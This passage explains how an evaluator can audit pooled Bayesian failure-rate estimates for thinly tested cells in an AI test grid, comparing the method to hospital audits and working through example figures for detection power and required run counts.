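An evaluator can copy the hospital audit by pooling new runs from many thinly tested cells. Suppose 400 of the 3,200 cells have had only five runs each and actually fail 2% of the time, while the rest of the grid fits the Beta(1, 499) population, with an average failure rate of 0.2%. About 90% of the 400 cells will have passed all five runs, and each of those gets a pooled estimate of 1/505, or 0.20%. Even a cell with one failure gets only 0.40%.

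The audit has four steps:

1. Choose the group by the number of earlier runs or by customer use, without looking at failures.
2. Use the pooled model to predict the total number of failures in a new set of runs.
3. Run the same requests in every cell of the group, and in a sample of well-tested cells for comparison.
4. Compare the actual total with the prediction.

With five new runs per cell, or 2,000 in total, the model predicts about four failures, but the evaluator should see about 40. Each cell provides little evidence, but together they show that the target is wrong. The audit can also detect smaller errors. If the group's true rate were 0.6%, three times the prediction, there would be an 85% chance of at least nine failures, compared with about 2% if the true rate were the predicted 0.2%.

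The comparison with well-tested cells replaces matching patients. Because every cell receives the same requests, harder requests in one group can't explain a difference between the groups. Hospital researchers can't send the same patient to two hospitals, so the AI audit would be stronger than the hospital audit in this respect.

If the group fails the audit, the evaluator can give it its own shrinkage target. With a Beta(1, 49) population, for example, an untested cell in the group would have an estimated failure rate of 2%. This creates the same unfairness as in hospitals, because a safe cell in the group would need 450 clean runs to bring its estimate down to 0.2%.

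If the group instead passes all 2,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on its average failure rate is about 0.15%, but this bound doesn't apply to each cell. Suppose one of the 400 cells fails 10% of the time and the others fail 0.2% of the time. The bad cell raises the expected total only from 4.0 to 4.5 failures, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and it has a 59% chance of passing all five of its runs. The evaluator would need 29 runs in that cell to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Without knowing which cell it is, the evaluator would need 29 runs in every cell, or 11,600 in total.
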